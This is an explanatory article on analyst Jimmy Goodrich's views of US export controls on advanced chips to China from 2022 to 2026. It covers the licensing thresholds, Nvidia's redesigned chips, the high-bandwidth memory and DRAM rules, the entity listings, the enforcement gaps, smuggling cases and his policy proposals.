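# Jimmy Goodrich's assessment of US chip export controls on China since 2022

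## Goodrich's background and the rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Jimmy Goodrich is an analyst of Chinese technology who has commented publicly on US export controls for advanced chips since the government introduced them in October 2022. An export control requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The chip controls are meant to keep China from buying the processors that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems and from acquiring the machines to make such processors itself. The government widened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Goodrich first spoke about them for the US chip industry and later as a researcher and consultant, and his longest statements date from 2024.

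Goodrich spent seven years in China's technology sector, partly at the network-equipment maker Cisco Systems, and then directed China policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington. He then spent almost ten years as vice president for global policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), where he worked on supply chains, trade, export controls and Chinese industrial policy. SIA's members account for 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), where he is now a senior fellow, credits him with a key role in securing $52 billion for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip production.

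His second current post is at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. IGCC's staff profile *Jimmy Goodrich* lists him as a consultant to RAND, while the Washington think tank CSIS lists him as RAND's senior advisor for technology analysis. He also advises Western technology firms, start-ups, venture capital funds and other investors on China. IGCC does not name these clients, so it is unclear whether any of them stands to gain or lose from the controls he discusses.

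### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls and issues export licences. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry sets technical limits and names the destinations it covers. If a product meets those limits and the buyer is in a covered country, the exporter must apply for a licence. BIS refuses nearly all applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", while in case-by-case review it weighs the level of the technology, the customer and the seller's safeguards. BIS can also require a licence for goods that appear in no restrictive entry, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose.

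The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to, even when the technical limits in other rules would allow the export.

Both tools would miss many chips if they covered only goods made in the United States, because factories in Asia make many of the chips that American firms design. The foreign direct product rule closes part of that gap by extending US controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential machinery derives from such technology. In October 2022 BIS created two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips bound for China and one for parts of Chinese supercomputers. It also wrote a stricter version for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, the server maker Sugon and a unit of the AI company SenseTime.

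### The October 2022 rule

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the rule of 7 October 2022 "the most expansive export control action in decades". BIS justified the rule by arguing that advanced chips and supercomputers help China design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance.

An AI chip needed a licence only if it met both of BIS's conditions, one on interconnect bandwidth and one on speed. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS set the threshold at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and excluding traffic with the chip's own working memory. Bandwidth matters because developers train a large model on many chips at once, and the chips must keep passing results to one another. To measure speed, BIS multiplied the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each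 operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives two examples that exactly meet this threshold, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. Weighting by bit length keeps a designer from avoiding the limit by quoting whichever kind of operation gives the lower count.

Chipmaking equipment, meaning the machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip, fell under a mixture of controls. BIS listed some machines outright, such as tools that fill very narrow gaps with tungsten or cobalt. It expected only about 50 extra licence applications a year from that list, against 1,600 for chips and computers. The wider restriction turned on the customer. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knew that the item would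 go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines "advanced" separately for each kind of chip:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, with transistors that rise from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
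- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned factories above these thresholds faced a presumption of denial. Factories in China owned by US or allied companies got case-by-case review. BIS also required licences for parts that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking equipment.

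The last element covered American engineers and companies that sell, move or service foreign machines containing nothing that brings them under US jurisdiction. BIS required these "US persons" to obtain a licence before doing any of this for an advanced chip factory in China. Older rules of this kind applied mostly when a person knew that the work served a weapons programme. BIS reasoned that this had become too hard to know because of China's policy of merging civilian and military research.

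All the rules took effect within two weeks, with the equipment entries on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip limits on 21 October. BIS later defended the pace, saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) responded the same day. Its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) accepted the aim of protecting national security and asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and together with other countries. Goodrich was the association's vice president at the time, and its *SIA Member Update* named him as one of two contacts for members with questions about the rules. The statement is the association's and does not carry his name.

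Goodrich discussed the October 2022 rules on a web panel on 4 November 2022 as the SIA's vice president. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (2022), he objected that the United States had acted without its allies, who were not yet "on board". He argued that until they were, the rules would "encourage the de-Americanization" of intellectual property and supply chains, and multinational companies deciding where to develop new technology would look to Singapore, Malaysia, India or Australia. He added that some firms were forecasting revenue losses of $1 billion to $2.5 billion.

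The association explained its reasoning in formal comments to BIS in January 2023. It mainly argued that a US-only rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive". The foreign direct product rule binds a foreign manufacturer only while it uses American technology, so each extension of the rule gives foreign firms a reason to stop using American parts in their designs. Some would do so even where the rule did not apply to them, because they could not be sure that it didn't. By the association's count, BIS now had nine types of foreign direct product rule, which only a small group of specialists understood. The problem was more direct for chipmaking equipment, because BIS had not applied a foreign direct product rule to it in 2022. In many cases, a foreign toolmaker could keep selling what its American rivals could not, and spend the income on research.

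Where allies did not adopt similar controls, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) asked for licences to sell civilian goods that Chinese customers could buy elsewhere. China accounted for 36% of US chip revenue in 2021, so the association has an obvious interest in looser rules, though the argument about incentives does not depend on who makes it. At that stage, Goodrich and the association had a plausible mechanism for harm and some companies' forecasts, but no evidence that harm had already occurred.

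The government partly met the main condition by negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls closer to its own, although differences remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In the preamble to its next rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also replied to the comments. The preamble does not identify commenters, but one passage it summarises matches the SIA's complaint about complexity nearly word for word. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but still simplified the entry for AI chips.

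### Nvidia's redesigned chips and the October 2023 rule

A more pressing reason for the new rule was that Nvidia had found a way around the old one. The 2022 limits covered its two leading AI processors, the A100 and the H100, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both processing speed and interconnect speed. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers with slower links, running at 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service gives the earlier speed as 600, but that is the A100's figure, and the H100's link was faster. The calculation speed that matters most for AI did not change. An A800 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, which exceeded the processing limit, yet it was still legal to sell. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

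BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. On 17 October 2023 it announced a revised test, in force from 17 November, that dropped the interconnect condition. The new test kept the old speed score but renamed it total processing performance and explained more clearly how to calculate it. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 now needed one.

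Buyers still had a second way around the limit, which was to join together a larger number of weaker chips, each under 4,800. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that simply lowering the limit to 1,600 would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued models. BIS instead added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic circuits. Density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is.

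The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two measures as follows for chips designed or marketed for data centres. Each chip is treated according to the first row that fits it.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
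| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| All other chips | | No licence under this entry |

A chip that scores 4,800 on 800 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6. Cutting it in half gives two chips that each score 2,400 on 400 square millimetres. Their density is still 6, so each still needs a licence. A designer can avoid the test only by bringing a chip's score below 1,600. The rules were lighter for chips for other markets, such as gaming. Those scoring below 4,800 were unrestricted, and sellers had to notify BIS about those scoring above it.

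The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit.

BIS also extended the chip limits from China and Macau to 43 more countries, and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign branches and using data centres abroad. It put the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the equipment controls.

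The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) repeated its earlier objection in *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023), warning that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could hurt American chipmakers without making the country safer. There is no known comment by Goodrich on the 2023 rule, and neither of his biographies gives the date he left the SIA, so there is no good reason to treat the statement as his.

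*All In* (2023), from the New York research firm Rhodium Group, summed up the rule's message to chip designers as "don't even bother" to develop a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia nevertheless announced a chip for China in November 2023, the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer working cores. At 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is less than half of 4,800 and 32 points below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement can begin.

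Because the H20's total score of 2,368 is above 1,600, its density still matters. It would need a full licence if its logic circuits covered 400 square millimetres or less, and notice to BIS if they covered 740 or less. The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres. If the H20 uses the same silicon, its density is about 2.9, too low for either requirement to apply. Under this formula, keeping a large chip and switching part of it off was an advantage because the larger area lowered the density.

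Nvidia reduced the H20's calculating speed but kept its fast memory, which neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test measured. The chip has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. HBM makes the H20 well suited to inference, which means running a model after training. BIS did not restrict sales of HBM to China until December 2024, and it first required a licence for the H20 in 2025.

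## Memory chips and entity listings: his May 2024 warning and the December 2024 rule

Goodrich pointed out a gap in the controls on memory chips about six months before BIS acted on it. In *China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy*, published on IGCC's blog on 29 May 2024, he wrote that Chinese memory makers hoped to use loopholes in the 2022 controls, which "currently do not restrict 3D in-die stacking" of DRAM. He considered the Chinese efforts "still nascent" and far behind those of the leading foreign firms, which already used such techniques in high-volume production.

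The loophole arose because BIS had defined advanced DRAM by half-pitch alone. A factory could stay above the 18-nanometre limit, fit more memory into the same area by adding layers, and still avoid the strict controls on advanced factories. Goodrich's phrase "in-die stacking" seems to refer to layers of memory cells inside a single chip, whereas HBM is a stack of several finished chips. The old definition missed both methods, although Goodrich did not mention HBM by name.

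### How HBM works and why the early rules missed it

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches narrow holes through DRAM chips, fills them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias, and bonds the chips into a stack. The stack goes into the same package as the processor, so data travel a very short distance over more than a thousand connections at once.

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Suppose a model takes up 80 gigabytes and the processor must read all of it to produce each word of an answer. Memory that delivers 800 gigabytes per second then limits the processor to ten words a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Memory four times as fast raises the limit to forty. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that processors have improved faster than memory, so memory speed limits many AI operations. CSIS's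 *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the analyst Gregory Allen, cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

The 2022 and 2023 tests measured only processors, so a Chinese company could not buy an H100 but could buy the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for a processor of its own design. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. Huawei's main AI processor at the time, the Ascend 910B, used Samsung's HBM2E generation of the memory, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

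### The new limits on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its third large package of chip controls on 2 December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced a measure called memory bandwidth density, which is the data rate of a memory stack divided by its area. A stack needs a licence for export to China if its density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. All high-bandwidth memory (HBM) then in production exceeded that figure. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a designer could otherwise avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks. Chinese-owned buyers face a presumption of denial, while foreign companies operating in China can expect approval.

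A licence exception covers older HBM with a density below 3.3. A stack that delivers 300 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimetres, for example, has a density of 3 and could qualify. The conditions are strict:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and the designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly.
- The memory must go straight to the site that will package it with the processor, and that site cannot be at a Chinese factory making advanced chips.
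- A packaging site without a US or allied owner must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the memory stacks in them. The seller must resolve a discrepancy of more than 1% or report it to BIS.
- The finished chip generally has to stay below the limits for AI processors.

CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold for the ban itself, but the rule sets it at 2. The exception explains the difference, since officials told CSIS they meant to keep allowing sales of HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, under close checks.

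The HBM control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 to China with HBM3, a newer generation than the HBM2E that Huawei could no longer buy separately. In this respect, the rule protected Nvidia from its main Chinese competitor. The H20 became the most sought-after AI processor in China, and analysts projected shipments of 1.4 million in 2025 before the US government restricted it that year, according to ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances*.

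The change closest to Goodrich's point was a new definition of advanced DRAM. BIS replaced the half-pitch test with two others. DRAM now counted as advanced if each memory cell covered less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip or stack held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The second test uses the footprint of the whole stack, so extra layers now count toward the density. A chip that holds 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre is below the threshold by itself, but a stack of four holds 0.60 and exceeds it.

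The cell-area test addresses a different way around the old limit. In the usual layout, a DRAM cell takes up six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so an 18-nanometre cell covers 6 × 0.018² = 0.0019 square micrometres. A more compact layout needs only four squares. With a half-pitch of 19 nanometres, just outside the 2022 limit, such a cell covers 4 × 0.019² = 0.0014 square micrometres, so the new test covers it. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had already presented an 18-nanometre design with the compact layout at an industry conference, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules*.

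BIS corrected these numbers within weeks, explaining that it had taken them from a theoretical industry model and that the cells in real 18-nanometre DRAM were larger (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The December definition had therefore missed some of the factories BIS meant to cover. In January, BIS raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits and added a third test for chips with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. By the formula above, a 19-nanometre cell in the usual layout covers 0.0022 square micrometres, so only the January definition covers it.

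The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it made the change because the half-pitch test had let factories increase density "by stacking DRAM in three dimensions" without falling under the controls, which closely matches what Goodrich had written. This confirms his reading of the 2022 rule, but it does not show that his article prompted the new one, because other American commentators had named HBM as a likely target by early 2024. Goodrich does not appear to have commented publicly on HBM, CXMT or the new listings since. He recorded an interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, on the day BIS released the rule, but the interview does not cover it.

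### Chipmaking equipment and foreign suppliers

A ban on HBM sales would achieve little if Chinese firms could buy the machines to make HBM themselves. BIS therefore added equipment that etches through-silicon vias to the list of machines that need a licence for any customer in China. It tried to spare older processes by covering only machines that quickly and uniformly etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Another new entry covers machines that deposit insulating material in holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, which BIS described as characteristic of three-dimensional DRAM. That entry addresses stacking inside a chip, the method Goodrich's wording suggests.

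The package also contained two new foreign direct product rules. One applies to advanced chipmaking equipment made abroad and bound for China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much longer list of equipment but only for certain organisations on the Entity List. A single chip made with US-derived equipment can be enough to bring a foreign machine under either rule, and BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made that way. CSIS noted that the rules could conceivably reach every chipmaking machine in the world.

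These rules partly addressed the industry's January 2023 complaint that foreign toolmakers could sell equipment that American ones could not. They also made it much harder to escape US jurisdiction by removing American parts, since a toolmaker would also have to replace every chip in the machine. For much of the equipment, BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls and from 33 listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on that list.

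### The entity listings

A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 organisations. Most are Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and their subsidiaries, including Naura, whose revenue had passed $1 billion in two of the previous four quarters. The additions also include the design-software company Empyrean and two investment firms that the bureau accused of helping China acquire foreign chipmakers.

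BIS gave 16 organisations a stricter status called Footnote 5, nine of them new to the Entity List and seven already on it. An ordinary listing restricts goods already under US jurisdiction, and Footnote 5 also restricts the longer list of foreign-made equipment. The 16 include subsidiaries of SMIC (China's largest contract chipmaker), the Huawei-linked DRAM maker SwaySure, and XMC, which is developing HBM.

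XMC is a subsidiary of YMTC, the flash-memory maker that Goodrich had mentioned in May 2024. He wrote that "damaging sanctions" had cut off YMTC's ability to serve global markets. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, when, according to CSIS, Apple had been planning to use its chips in iPhones. The listing restricts what YMTC can buy but does not forbid others to buy from it, so any loss of foreign customers was indirect. The effect on YMTC's supplies is less clear. Industry sources told CSIS that the company still obtained most of the US equipment it wanted through shell companies and partners, of which XMC was arguably the most important.

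XMC nevertheless received a new licence exception for factories that do not currently make advanced chips. It allows sellers to supply older equipment if they notify BIS 45 days ahead, report the installation and confirm each year that the factory is not using the equipment for advanced chips. CSIS objected that XMC was planning to greatly expand in HBM and could buy machines for ordinary chips now and convert them later.

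The objection applies more widely, because much chipmaking equipment works for both old and new generations of chips, and the legal limit depends on which factory receives it. BIS treats each building as a separate factory. Rhodium Group described Chinese firms putting a nominally older factory next to an advanced one and joining the two with a "wafer bridge". BIS responded by making such connections a warning sign for exporters, who must now assume that both buildings make advanced chips unless they can show otherwise. That blocks the simplest version of the scheme, but sellers still have to find out what happens inside a Chinese factory.

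### The dispute over CXMT and stockpiling

CXMT was the most disputed omission from the Entity List. CSIS called it one of only two Chinese firms with a credible path to advanced HBM, the other presumably being XMC. CXMT had reportedly increased its output from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, each wafer being a silicon disc that holds many chips. This made it a very large customer for foreign toolmakers, and CSIS thought their interest in those sales explained the omission. CSIS also repeated an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued strongly against listing CXMT. Being without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, would hold CXMT back less than it does processor makers; Micron had remained competitive without them.

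Rhodium Group also noticed the omission but thought it was strategic, with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relying on the new equipment rules to keep CXMT from getting the machines it needed for HBM. In January 2025, after both analyses had appeared, BIS strengthened that strategy by extending the Footnote 5 restrictions on foreign equipment to any factory making advanced processors or DRAM, whether or not its owner was on the list. In principle this covers CXMT's advanced factories, but it applies only if the seller knows what the factory makes. Listing CXMT would remove that condition.

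Critics also thought the rule had come too late. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM would probably be the next target, and by early August Chinese firms were buying it in large quantities. CXMT had reportedly begun acquiring HBM equipment in February 2024. BIS then gave HBM sellers until 31 December, almost a month, to comply, although it had defended its two-week schedule in 2022 as a way to prevent stockpiling. The day after the release, Welch and Schneider (2024) suggested in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that stockpiling might already have made the rules partly obsolete. CSIS considered the delay one of the greatest weaknesses of the US approach, since the government updated its rules about once a year and Chinese buyers reacted within weeks.

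Rhodium Group made the fullest case for the rule. It argued that news reports had underestimated the package by looking at its parts separately. The HBM limit cut Huawei off from foreign memory, the equipment rules made domestic replacement harder, and the listings discouraged foreign suppliers from dealing with Huawei's partners at all. Stockpiles would help only temporarily, because each new generation of AI processors needs faster memory and no Chinese firm could yet make even HBM2E. CSIS criticized the rule but agreed that the controls' greatest effects were probably still to come. It also found the long list of names useful because officials in Japan and the Netherlands could apply it without investigating each buyer. Rhodium admitted that earlier controls had sped up China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers and that the new ones depended on allied cooperation.

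### HBM and CXMT up to late 2026

Goodrich's view in 2024 that Chinese firms were well behind in HBM but would keep making progress has held up fairly well. In 2025, after the US government restricted the H20, ChinaTalk estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind the leading firms and reported that it aimed to make HBM3 in 2026 and its successor, HBM3E, in 2027. It is unclear whether CXMT met the first target. ChinaTalk later reported that CXMT had been closing the gap but still put its HBM2 more than two generations behind the products of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

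Grunewald and Akula argued in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (February 2026) that significant gaps in US policy were still helping China catch up. They also reported that DRAM prices had risen by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because manufacturers were moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. High prices probably help CXMT too, since it mostly sells ordinary DRAM.

The government had several chances to list CXMT. The Commerce Department considered doing so, according to a 2026 news report on the trading site MEXC, but relations with China then changed. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, adding an estimated 20,000 in China alone. The department suspended this rule for a year and paused export control actions affecting China after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, according to Koren's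 *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*.

The Defense Department took a different course and put CXMT on its own list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. In February 2026 it published and quickly withdrew an updated version, and in June it issued one that named both CXMT and YMTC. Michael Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed the decision. The list serves as a warning to contractors and investors, but it does not itself prohibit exports, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). CXMT, by then the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, sued to have its name removed and denied any affiliation with the Chinese military, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026).

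Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* on 12 November 2026 that Senator Tom Cotton wanted to bar CXMT from the US market. The company was not known to be on the Entity List at that point. CXMT would lose American customers if its products were banned, while a listing would restrict its access to the machines and parts it needs to make HBM.

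## Enforcement: his main criticism, his proposals and what followed

Goodrich's main criticism of the controls was that the US government had done too little to check where the goods went. "Your rules are only as good as the ones you enforce," he said in the December 2024 Hoover Institution interview, and he thought enforcement had been lacking "over the last couple of administrations", which includes Donald Trump's first term as well as Joe Biden's. Asked what he wished the Biden administration had done differently on China, he chose better implementation of the export controls. He thought a government that takes months to draft a rule, and uses political capital to win over allies and industry, should be committed to carrying it out.

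He conceded that this was hard. The supply chains are deep and cross many jurisdictions, and the rules are so arcane that they "require teams of lawyers to understand". He mentioned two failures without giving details. Chinese firms had obtained chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and had smuggled in others.

### How restricted chips reached China

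Since 2020, TSMC has needed a licence to supply Huawei, because a foreign direct product rule covers chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US equipment. Huawei got around the rule by using shell companies to deceive TSMC about who the customer was, and TSMC made about 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processors, according to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief. The deception was discovered when TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei product.

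The case fits Goodrich's criticism because the sale was already illegal and a private company exposed it. It also showed a weakness in the rule, which left TSMC to work out who its real customer was. Before leaving office, the Biden administration told chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless they have specified evidence that it isn't. A member of the House of Representatives has since called on the government to enforce that requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

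Smugglers instead used front companies. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence if its parent company was not in China or another restricted country. A front company could therefore make a purchase that looked lawful, then illegally send the goods on. The Cipher Brief describes a ring trading as "Luxuriate Your Life" that reportedly bought $390 million of Dell and Supermicro servers in 2024 and moved them to Malaysia for delivery to Chinese customers.

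Inspections did not reliably catch this. In the January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Goodrich described a reported case in which Nvidia inspected a data centre once to confirm that its chips were there, and the operators then packed up the whole site and shipped it out. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress about a report that smugglers, warned of a coming inspection, had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

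*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, collected news reports that together suggested tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. One order reportedly covered servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including the rest of the server. An ordinary buyer paid about $30,000 for the chip alone.

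### BIS's staff and budget

Goodrich said on ChinaTalk that BIS was "quite limited in its enforcement capability." Staffing figures in *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, partly support his view. BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in 2024, an increase of 45%. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that is separate from export controls and protects American communications and technology supply chains. Without that office, the increase was 78 positions, or 19%.

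The growth was also uneven. Enforcement positions rose from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024, while licensing positions went from 217 to 218, although the licensing side's work had expanded to cover far more trade with China and Russia. GAO found that BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016, so it could not say how many people it needed. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 funded positions were vacant.

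These numbers show a small agency with a growing workload, but GAO did not measure how many illegal chip sales more staff would have stopped. The majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looked more directly at results, and reported in December 2024 that BIS had too little money and relied too heavily on chip companies to police themselves. They studied American chips in Russian weapons, so their findings apply to China only by analogy, though BIS enforces export controls on both countries.

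The Commerce Department later asked Congress to raise BIS's budget by 77% for fiscal 2026, from $171 million to $303 million, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

### Slow and complicated rules as a rival explanation

Three other analysts put much of the blame on the rules themselves in a discussion for ChinaTalk, recorded the same day as Goodrich's Hoover interview. In the version Welch and Schneider published, Allen said the yearly updates were slow because the Commerce Department had to negotiate rules that satisfied other US agencies, American industry and several foreign governments. The result was more than 200 pages of rules.

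Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that China's share of purchases from the major equipment makers had risen from around 30% to the high 40s after the October 2022 rule, because buyers realised how much they could still get. He also objected to leaving Huawei-linked factories off the Entity List until they produced advanced chips, since by then most of their equipment is in place. Allen compared this practice to criminal law, in which suspects are presumed innocent. He preferred the standard used in counterintelligence, where someone can lose a security clearance on suspicion alone.

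The two diagnoses overlap. The host, Jordan Schneider, also complained that the government had not imposed large fines, and Goodrich himself had pointed out a loophole in the memory rules in May 2024. Telling them apart would require checking whether each shipment broke a rule in force at the time. Better enforcement could have stopped the TSMC orders and the smuggled servers, but not sales of the A800, the H20 or, before December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, which were all legal.

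CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided 10% of the computing capacity China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, and 6% of the capacity it acquired for running them. The other sources CNAS considered were H20s, which were legal, and Huawei processors made by TSMC or by SMIC in China. By the median estimates, stopping all smuggling would have removed a fairly small share of the total. But the estimates are rough, with ranges of 1% to 40% for training and 1% to 30% for running models, and the TSMC-made chips were also an enforcement failure. The evidence for 2024 therefore supports Goodrich's complaint but does not show that enforcement was the larger problem.

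Black-market prices would be another useful test. If BIS hired more investigators without changing the rules, successful enforcement should make smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive. If prices barely moved while China's computing capacity kept growing, the main gap would probably be in what the rules allow.

### His proposals

Goodrich came closest to an enforcement plan when he discussed the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. He told ChinaTalk that checking every data centre without first knowing where the centres and chips were was "like finding a needle in a haystack". The government needed "full-time visibility" of the chips' locations, he said, and could get it if companies built controls into the chips. BIS had asked industry about this in October 2023 and got a lukewarm response. If companies would not do it, he said, the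 only alternative was a worldwide licensing scheme like the diffusion rule.

In the same episode, Lennart Heim of RAND explained that the rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 friendly countries could buy AI chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and everyone else could buy them under conditions. Orders below the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s qualified for an exception. Larger orders needed a licence and counted toward a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s, unless the buyer had become a "verified end user" by meeting security requirements and accounting for its chips twice a year.

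A verified American company could build almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and 18 friendly countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million chips, for example, could have placed up to 250,000 outside the group, including no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

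Heim also described a way to check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal has to go there and back. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could use this method to detect that a chip had moved to Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away.

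Goodrich supported the aim of the diffusion rule but questioned whether the Commerce Department could carry out "something of this magnitude". The doubt follows from his criticism of enforcement, since a bureau that struggled to enforce narrower rules would have had to track chips across most of the world. He was less worried by the companies' objections, which he compared to carmakers' early opposition to seat belts.

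His other proposals came mainly from a February 2024 CSIS commentary, *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*. He warned that Chinese researchers might use supercomputers in the Gulf that they could not build at home. As evidence, he cited a Saudi university that had advertised its supercomputers in China and hosted visiting fellows from Chinese defence-related universities. He wanted American companies to invest in chip factories and data centres in the United States instead.

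| Proposal | Date | How specific | What it contains and leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implement the export controls better | December 2024 | Low | No figure for staff, budget, inspections or fines |
| Track chips through licensing or controls built into the chip | January 2025 | Medium | Names two mechanisms but no design for the chip controls |
| Reconsider the diffusion rule if China can make millions of comparable AI processors | January 2025 | Medium | Says what evidence would change his mind but sets no date or exact threshold |
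| Put security conditions on chip sales to the Gulf | February 2024 | Low | Calls for "appropriate regulation" without describing it |
| Create a joint venture to make AI chips in the United States | February 2024 | High | Names the partners, the product and TSMC's ventures in Germany and Japan as models, but no cost |
| Fund a National AI Computing Initiative | February 2024 | Medium | Names the recipients and suggests billions in grants, but no exact budget |
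| Use government purchasing and tax credits to support US chips and AI | February 2024 | Low | Gives no rates or amounts |
| Limit joint research with China that has a clear military use | December 2024 | Medium | Adds disclosure of funding and cites MIT as a model, but draws no exact line |

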